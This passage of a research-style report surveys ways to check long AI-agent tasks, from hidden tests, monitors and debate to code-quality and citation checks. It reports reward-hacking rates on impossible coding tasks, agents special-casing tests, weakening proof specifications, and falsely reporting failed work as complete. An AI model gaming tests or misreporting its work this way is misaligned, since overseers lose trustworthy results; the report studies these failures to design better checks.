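Models also still hack often when a task is impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, reports hacking rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. Telling the models not to hack lowered the rates to 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

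### Which checkers hold up better?

Hidden tests are a simple defense, because an agent can't fit its code to tests it hasn't seen. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful hacking to near zero. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, since tests also help agents that solve the tasks honestly. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved scores on the solvable tasks, though agents could still write code that treated the tests as special cases.

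Hidden tests also become less effective with repeated use. The agent usually needs to see a failed test to fix the problem, and then that test is no longer hidden. If each check reveals ten tests, a set of 500 lasts for 50 checks. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" makes the set last longer, but an agent can still get a faulty program accepted by trying repeatedly. If the tests wrongly accept 1% of faulty versions, and an agent submits 100 faulty versions that pass or fail independently, the tests have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

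AI judges may be better than hidden tests at identifying hacks. Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. In ImpossibleBench, though, AI monitors detected 86–89% of hacks on short problems but only 42–65% on bug-fixing tasks, so their performance may fall as tasks get more complex.

Developers can also keep a checker out of training. The Qwen team did this in one run, so its monitor could reveal the fall in clean results that the tests had concealed. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

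The main drawback of keeping a checker out of training is that the model can't learn from it. In the Qwen experiment, training with the monitor raised clean results by 20 percentage points. A developer who wants both that gain and a trustworthy measurement needs a second monitor and people to confirm its verdicts. The second monitor must also stay separate from training, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the model passes that monitor is indirectly fitting the model to it. This work must be repeated for each new model, but it can be spread across all the tasks the model does.

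Proof checkers should be the hardest checkers for a model to exploit during training, because a working one accepts only valid proofs. The model may instead learn to weaken the specification, which is why Ma and colleagues had to penalize attempts that did so. Fixing the specification in advance prevents this, but the model can still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

Models might also learn to exploit bugs in the proof checker, like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It is not known whether long training would lead a model to find such bugs. Keeping a second, independently written proof checker out of training is a precaution that requires no new human judgments and little machine time.

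## Can a long task be checked one step at a time?

Checkers tend to do better on small pieces of work. AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes, and long programs that pass their visible tests are more likely than short ones to fail hidden tests. An obvious response is to divide a long task into short steps and specify exactly what each step receives and must produce. As tasks get longer, the number of checks then grows, but each check stays small.

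The total cost of checking still grows with the length of the task. If an AI reviewer costs $3 per hour of delegated work, a 27-hour task costs $81 to check and a 270-hour task costs $810. But the time a person spends on checking could grow much more slowly if machines check all the steps and the person only approves how the task is divided.

Each check also has to be more reliable as the task gets longer. For the whole task to be 99% reliable, a 27-step task can tolerate a failure rate of about 0.037% per step, and a 270-step task only a tenth of that.

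### Checking a proof by sampling it

Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* describes a verifier that checks a mathematical proof by reading the same small number of bits however long the proof is. For every true theorem, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts. If the theorem is false, the verifier rejects any supposed proof with a probability that doesn't depend on the proof's length. If that probability is one half, ten independent checks will all accept a supposed proof of a false theorem less than once in a thousand times.

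Reading a few random lines wouldn't verify an ordinary proof. A single false line can ruin a proof of a million lines, and a random sample of ten lines would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random checks reveal errors only if the writer puts the proof in a format that spreads the effect of any error across the whole proof.

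A proof format can encode many steps in one polynomial, so that changing any step changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier compares two such polynomials at a point chosen at random from a trillion, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in a million.

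All of this requires a formal claim, meaning one that can be settled by applying fixed rules. "This is a valid Lean proof of this theorem" and "this program produced this output from this input" are formal claims, but "this program does what the shop's owner wants" is not.

The method also saves more machine time than human time. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers", as quoted in *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*. That is useful when repeating a computation would take too much machine time. A survey by Arora introduces the idea with an imaginary proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. Proof checkers checked all of the real proof in minutes, so sampling would have saved little, and it wouldn't have helped people check the theorem's statement and definitions.

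### Two models argue and a person judges

Debate aims for a similar reduction in checking when a person has to be the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI models to argue over an answer while a person decides which one wins. The approach depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose a writer model gives the result of a calculation with a million steps and the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and a critic model points to a half that does. The writer then gives the intermediate result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. This takes 20 rounds, and a person checks only that step. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round.

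With perfect players, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, even if they take an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues tested a much simpler case, in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. When the classifier could see six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

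*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about code might go. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

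### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic has to know where the mistake is, which isn't always possible. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

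One illustration of the difficulty uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Dividing the range further doesn't help, because almost all of the smaller ranges contain no factor.

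Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could notice that one side's argument depends on a much harder problem. The physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones. A debater can construct such an argument by repeatedly adding relevant claims that sound plausible but have about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. The judge then sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up.

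One remedy is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But for code, this would mean documenting every part in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long even for an AI to write.

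Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's job instead. A "prover" splits its claim into smaller ones, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, so the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw.

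Suppose an argument depends on five claims, and both models can determine that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 20% chance of being false. The prover can't pick out a badly wrong probability, so it gains little. The estimator's probabilities also fit the correct conclusion that the argument as a whole fails.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two conditions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, but the process may reject correct ones too. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.)

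Stability is hard to achieve in software. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do. If each supporting study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if a program needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that the program fails could be as high as 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supplying many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them, and using Lean for claims that need exact proof.

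The computing needed can also grow steeply, since each additional claim per round multiplies the theorem's bound on the estimator's work by about eight. The theorem shows only that the rewards favor correct answers on average, so an individual debate may still end in the wrong verdict. Experiments have not yet shown whether training language models this way works.

### Contracts between components

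Software engineers have a more established way to divide the checking, called an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The `requires` and `ensures` lines in the Dafny example form a simple contract. A checker can examine each component separately, then confirm that the other components guarantee what that component assumes. If an agent later rewrites a component without changing its contract, only that component needs checking again.

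How fast the checking work grows depends on how the components are connected. If each component connects to three others, 100 components have 150 connections to check, and 1,000 have 1,500. But if every component can affect every other, the number of connections rises from 4,950 to 499,500.

Contracts can also leave out something important. Suppose a shop has one lamp left, and two agents have written these components:

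| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | The request names a real product | Returns the number of items in the warehouse |
| Checkout | The number from Stock is correct | Charges the customer and removes one item only if the number is at least 1 |

Each component meets its contract when tested alone, and Stock guarantees what Checkout assumes. Then Ann and Ben try to buy the lamp at the same moment:

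1. Checkout asks Stock about Ann's order and gets 1.
2. Checkout asks Stock about Ben's order and also gets 1.
3. Checkout charges Ann and removes the lamp, leaving 0.
4. Checkout charges Ben and removes another lamp, leaving −1.

The stock component returned the correct number both times. The two components work together correctly only if nothing changes between the query and the sale, but that condition is in neither contract. Tests with one customer at a time would pass, and a reviewer who read only one component might see nothing wrong.

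The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. Stock can offer a single operation that reserves the lamp and succeeds for only one customer. Writing the assumption down would have exposed the problem, since the shop obviously has more than one customer. But people can't list every assumption, and if the same model writes both components, it may well leave the same one out of both.

Checking an agent's individual actions has a similar weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce what agents may do. In one, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single result from a narrow area, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty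 rating.

### Results with no short check

Some claims don't divide into small checks. Suppose an agent plans a delivery route through 20 cities and claims that it is shorter than 1,000 miles. Adding up the 20 distances checks this claim. But if the agent claims that no shorter route exists, a brute-force check means comparing its route with about 6 × 10^16 others. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses this example to show that checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

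Better methods can, in many cases, prove that a route is the shortest without trying every route, but no known method gives a short proof in every case. Sikka and Sikka also argue that language models can't reliably check such work, because a model does only a limited amount of computation on its input. That argument is much weaker for agents, which can write a program and run it for as long as necessary.

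Debate can partly avoid the problem. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one model suggests Alaska for a vacation and the other can win by naming somewhere better, so the judge only has to compare two places. But this works only if the second model can find the better place. For software, a buyer can often replace "as fast as possible" with "twice as fast as the old version", which a machine can measure.

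### A million steps without an error

The longest experiment in step-by-step checking used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would typically make a mistake within the first hundred or so moves.

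Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER, a system that completed all the moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then. Each model call received the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting positions. MAKER discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

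For each move, MAKER collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. In the full run k was 3, so three matching answers settled a move immediately, while a two-to-one split required more votes. If p is the chance that one answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99, the formula gives:

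| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 0% |
| 2 | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 99.99% |

MAKER needed a lead of only 3 because GPT-4.1 mini was right more than 99% of the time.

Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. At p = 0.99, raising the lead k by one cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99, so the system can take about 99 times as many steps with the same reliability. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln s. Going from one million steps to 99 million would raise the votes per step from about four to five and the total about 120-fold, but none of those votes would take human time.

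This result depended heavily on how the researchers set up the task. They gave every agent a correct strategy and defined each step as one move, so no agent had to work out a plan. The size of the steps also matters. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves before a vote, the cost at p = 0.99 would be more than 10,000 times as high, because complete sequences would rarely match.

The formula also assumes errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, some steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

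Voting increases errors when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 60% of answers make the same mistake, requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of choosing it to 84%. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy, in contrast to a deterministic check. A short program could have checked every move against the rules of the puzzle, but MAKER only compared the model's answers with each other.

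Voting is harder to apply to software because two correct versions of a function rarely have identical text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, which would add another source of error. They have also had agents divide up the task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that is still far from dividing up a new product whose requirements are unclear.

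### Which steps are worth checking?

Checking every step of a coding agent's work is expensive, and it may not help much. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each action that an agent proposes, such as opening a file or editing code. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses among them. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified's 500 bug fixes, with these results for an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.7:

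| What the verifier checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| 3.43% of steps, using the trained small model | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Every step, using an untrained small model | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| Every step, using the agent's own model | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| Three complete attempts, using the agent's own model | 75.85% | 3.50 |

Checking selected steps gave the best result for the least extra money, though the cost figures exclude running the small model. A second agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost.

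MiniMax solved only about nine more tasks out of 500 with this method, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs. The gain is equivalent to catching and repairing 7% of the failures. The method also doesn't identify which finished fixes are wrong, so a person who needs to know still has to check them all.

Which steps were checked seemed to matter more than how many. In a preliminary experiment, checking only the steps in which the agent was finishing its work (4% of all steps) raised the share of tasks solved to 76.6%. When every fifth step was checked (21% of all steps), the agent solved 75.0%, slightly less than with no checking. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain.

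Many errors start long before the final steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run. Most errors were wrong decisions or invented facts, which later steps treated as correct.

One example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is sensible after asking the right person, so a check of each turn based on the agent's own description of events could have passed all 81.

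In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind the error. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the plan or instructions were already wrong.

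Wang and colleagues judged that an independent AI reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that fixing the task's requirements at the start could have done so in 67%. They didn't rerun the agents to test this. They also studied only failures, so the reviewer's false alarm rate on successful runs is unknown. Claude did the annotation, and it placed the start of the error within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

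These results suggest that people should focus their checking on the plan, before later steps depend on it. In the Bun port, a mistake in Sumner's translation guide could have spread to hundreds of files, and a reviewer who checked each file against the guide would not have caught it. The guide would also have worked for a program ten times as long that used the same patterns, but a plan for a new product gets longer with every feature.

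## Which qualities of software work do automated checks miss?

A program can pass every test and still be one that its owner would refuse. Suppose an agent adds gift wrapping to a shop's website. All the tests pass, but the owner could object for several reasons:

- **An unwritten requirement.** The code doesn't refund the wrapping fee when a customer cancels. A test could have caught this, but nobody had thought to ask for it.
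- **Code that is hard to read.** The agent copied the whole checkout function and altered a few lines. Software can count copied lines, but that is only a rough substitute for how hard the code is to follow.
- **A conflict with the owner's plans.** The code assumes that all prices are in dollars, and the owner wants to start selling in Europe next year. Nothing in the code shows that this is a mistake.

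### What maintainers turn down

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

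The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted rate was 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap between merge rates and the higher automated scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

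The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which would make the figure too high and make the models look worse than they were.

Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Better tests could have caught many of those, so style explains only part of the gap.

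The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review. METR expects that better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems. It found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

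Maintainers miss performance problems too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. Nine of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

### Can software measure readability?

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, used two substitutes for code quality. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known patterns of wasteful code. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. Each function gets a weight:

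complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 16 lines each with a complexity of 5. The large function weighs 16 × √100 = 160 and the small ones weigh 5 × √16 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

Splitting the large function into two, each with a complexity of 9, would reduce erosion to zero. The split might make the program easier to follow, or it might just spread the same tangled logic across two functions. An agent that had to meet an erosion target could do either.

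Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested quality more directly by measuring how well an agent could build on existing code. They removed the bodies of some functions in real projects and had a model write replacements. They kept the replacements that passed the existing tests, then gave the same model a further task, starting from either its own code or the original human code.

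Models did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three, one of which covered only 16 tasks. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

Standard measures of the starting code's complexity and length didn't predict which version would cause trouble. Differences in how the agent's code and the human code handled invalid input or errors were a better predictor. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. An AI judge traced about a fifth of the failures on agent code to such differences. So part of what looks like poor maintainability is a failure to meet an unwritten requirement that a test could have checked.

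### Designs that depend on what comes next

One SlopCodeBench problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files, and later requests add five other languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program has to rewrite a lot of it later. An agent that allows for other languages from the start has less to rewrite, but that extra work would be wasted if the owner never wanted more than Python. After the first request, both versions pass the same tests, and which one is better depends on the owner's plans.

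Even a few lines of code can have this problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in a project that checks data files. The maintainer wanted a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if the project later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place.

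The maintainer of that project had a rule for this case, so a checker could look for it. A rule for whether a change should exist at all is harder to write. Maintainers may not want to support a feature for the next ten years even if it works perfectly. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for the way a series of agents' changes can drift from a project's intended design. Reviewing each change by itself may not reveal the drift, because each one can look reasonable.

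### Agents that build on their own code

On a long task, an agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. SlopCodeBench measures this effect with 36 problems, each a series of three to eight requests in which the agent keeps building on its own code. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

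Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-written Python projects:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also rose about five times as fast in agents' code, but this compares an agent's response to a whole request with a single, possibly tiny, saved change in a human project. The patterns used to detect wasteful code came partly from watching agents, so they may miss kinds of wasteful code that people write.

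Telling agents which bad habits to avoid helped at the start. In three GPT models, it lowered erosion by 34–58% and verbosity by 28–36%. But in most cases the code then got worse at about the same rate as before, and the share of requests that agents completed correctly fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

The largest test of this kind, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), gave nine models 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, and has a time limit of two to four hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks.

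Across all the models, agents passed 40.7% of steps in the first fifth of a task and 27.8% in the last fifth. They passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Poor early work may explain this, but some tasks are hard throughout, and most steps also check earlier behavior, so one unrepaired fault can make every later step fail. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start agents on later steps from correct code, and Zeng and colleagues have not yet done so.

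The agents' own reports were little help in finding the failures. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents often stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One agent built a web page layout engine that passed all the public tests, but only two of those tests covered "floats", which are elements that text flows around. The 22 hidden tests for floats exposed a fault in how the engine handled them. The benchmark could include such tests because every step had a published standard, a reference program or an older version to check against, but a new product usually has none of these.

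Results from real projects are more encouraging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 changes by five commercial agents and comparable human contributors, including 90 days of maintenance after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Developers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex at half the rate of human changes, and changes by Cognition's Devin at 1.3 times that rate.

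Those figures reflect human review as well as the agents' work, since reviewers had already rejected some of the worst changes. Ninety days may also be too short for a poor design to cause trouble. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often rewrite logic that a project already has, and that reviewers tend to react neutrally or even positively. This duplication causes harm later, when someone fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

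### Teaching checkers a project's standards

Many of these standards can become automatic checks once someone writes them down. A linter, a program that enforces style rules, can check formatting and naming, and an AI judge can compare a change with a list of the project's conventions. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company that sells Devin, more than 20 maintainers turned their standards into tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and questions for an AI judge. One simple check runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. It would have helped with the performance fixes above, where in 17 of 28 cases the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code.

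Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the newer version of the benchmark, adds criteria for "thoroughness", which covers requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The new tasks are larger, but the standards are also stricter, so the drop doesn't show how much size matters.

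Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours for the original 150. A company wouldn't need that much care for everyday checks, and it could reuse its style rules on every task. But many of the criteria, like the one for `LOG_WARNING`, apply to only one task.

An AI model can write the criteria instead. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent read a project and write a rubric, a weighted list of things a good solution should do. A second model then scored each solution against the rubric. Writing a rubric typically cost 25 cents, and scoring a solution cost half a cent. When one solution to a task had passed the tests and another had failed, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time.

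That is a good result for a method that uses so few resources, but it measures agreement with tests, not with maintainers. A rubric that matched the tests perfectly would also approve the changes that METR's maintainers rejected.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which human raters decided whether bug fixes were valid. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a shared rubric for each bug, it rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. An AI judge reached 0.57 when two experts had improved the rubric and 0.38 when they hadn't. The experts had to repeat this work for every bug.

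Agreement between AI judges and developers also varies with the quality being judged. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), AI judges counted 18 kinds of problems in 100 code changes. The correlation between their counts and those of two experienced developers ranged from 0.395 to 0.684.

A cautious judge can still save time. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 attempts to combine conflicting edits. It accepted 64.6% of the good attempts and none that people had rejected. At those rates, if 800 of 1,000 attempts were good, it would approve about 517 and leave 483 for a person. However, this judge could compare each attempt with the developer's own solution, which doesn't exist for new work.

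### Does the unmeasured part grow with task length?

Automated checks probably miss more problems as tasks get longer, but nobody has measured this directly. Measuring it would require maintainers' verdicts on AI-written changes of many different sizes, and METR's study covered mostly small ones. The original human fixes in its sample averaged about 17 changed lines. Even at that size, maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the checks, so the problem already exists on short tasks.

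The evidence that agents' code gets worse over repeated changes is fairly strong, because the decline appears in most SlopCodeBench runs and across models from several companies. It is less clear how much this matters to the people who maintain the code. Patel and colleagues found that standard complexity measures didn't predict later failures, though they tested only two consecutive steps, with models now about a year old. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that studies of how long agents' code lasts can reach different conclusions depending on how they measure it.

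People would spend more time checking longer tasks even if quality per line stayed the same. A style guide works for a task of any length, but longer tasks involve more design decisions that depend on the owner's plans and more questions about unwritten requirements.

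## Can long reports, analyses and research be checked automatically?

An automated checker can run software to see what it does. Most other long tasks produce a document, such as a market analysis, a legal memo or a research paper, which usually can't be run. The main exceptions are spreadsheets, data analyses that come with their code, and mathematics written for a proof checker. For other documents, automated checking mostly means comparing the text with its sources.

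### Checking one claim at a time

In the standard method, a language model first splits the document into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. The checker then finds a source for each claim by opening the page the document cites or searching for one. Finally, a model judges whether the source supports the claim.

For example, the sentence "Online lamp sales in Germany grew 12% last year, to €500 million" contains two claims. If the cited page gives 12% as the growth for all furniture, it doesn't support the first claim, even though the page is real and on the right subject.

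SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, checked chatbot answers this way, using Google Search to look for evidence. Newer checkers open the pages cited in long research reports.

Splitting the text does seem to help. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested ways to find factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8% of reviewers' comments contained such errors. It reports that checking each comment's premises against the paper and flagging the most suspicious 5% of comments found errors two to three times as often as picking comments at random. Still, only about 10–14% of the flagged comments contained an error. GPT-5.5 did little better than random when it judged whole comments.

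Claim-by-claim checking can establish whether a citation exists, a quotation is accurate, a figure matches its source and a sum adds up. Some of these checks don't need a language model, since an ordinary program can compare a quotation with the original or recalculate a total. But the method can't easily detect a missing fact, evidence given too much weight, or a conclusion that doesn't follow, because no single source settles any of these.

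### A market analysis with no false citations

Suppose the owner of a lamp shop in the United States asks an agent whether to start selling in Germany. The agent returns ten pages with 60 cited claims and recommends going ahead, based on this calculation:

- German shoppers spend €500 million a year on lamps online, according to a trade association. A 0.2% share would be €1 million.
- The average order is €50, so the shop would get 20,000 orders.
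- A German lamp retailer keeps €20 per order after paying for the lamp and its delivery, according to its annual report. On 20,000 orders, that comes to €400,000.
- Staff and advertising would cost €150,000, according to quotes from suppliers, which leaves a profit of €250,000 a year.

The citations and arithmetic are all correct. But the German retailer ships from a warehouse in Germany, and the shop would have to ship from the United States, which costs €15 more per order. Each year, that would add €300,000 in shipping costs, and the shop would lose €50,000.

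The claim about the retailer is true, but the mistake is applying its figure to a different business. The extra shipping cost isn't in any of the 60 claims, so a claim checker has nothing to look up. The checker might flag the 0.2% share as unsupported, but every forecast needs some assumptions.

A program could also help by varying each number to see which changes would reverse the recommendation. The shop loses money if it keeps less than €7.50 per order, so the owner knows to check the €20 figure carefully. The owner could also list the costs that any such analysis must cover, such as delivery, customs duty and returns, and have a model check the report against the list. This list is a specification that the owner can reuse for the next country.

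### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Many real reports would fail even the citation check. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required them to search the web and cite what they found. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the specific claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 had 47.7%. At those rates, a report with 60 cited claims would contain about 14 unsupported claims if Claude wrote it and 31 if GPT-5.4 did.

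When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92%, so someone who spot-checks a long report by clicking a few links and skimming the pages could easily trust it too much.

The figures depend on how strictly the checker counts. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than the writer intended. A claim may also be supported by a different page cited elsewhere in the same answer, as *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found for a substantial fraction of claims.

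How a checker treats partial support matters even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in AI answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A checker would therefore pass 84% of these citations if it accepted partial support, but 37% if it required full support. The choice of judge matters too, since a second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. These differences may help explain why *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on another benchmark.

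An agent can revise a report after the checker flags a problem, but the revision needs checking too. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations when it revised its reports. Rechecking the whole report takes more machine time, but people only need to look at the flags the agent can't resolve.

### Finding known errors in scientific papers

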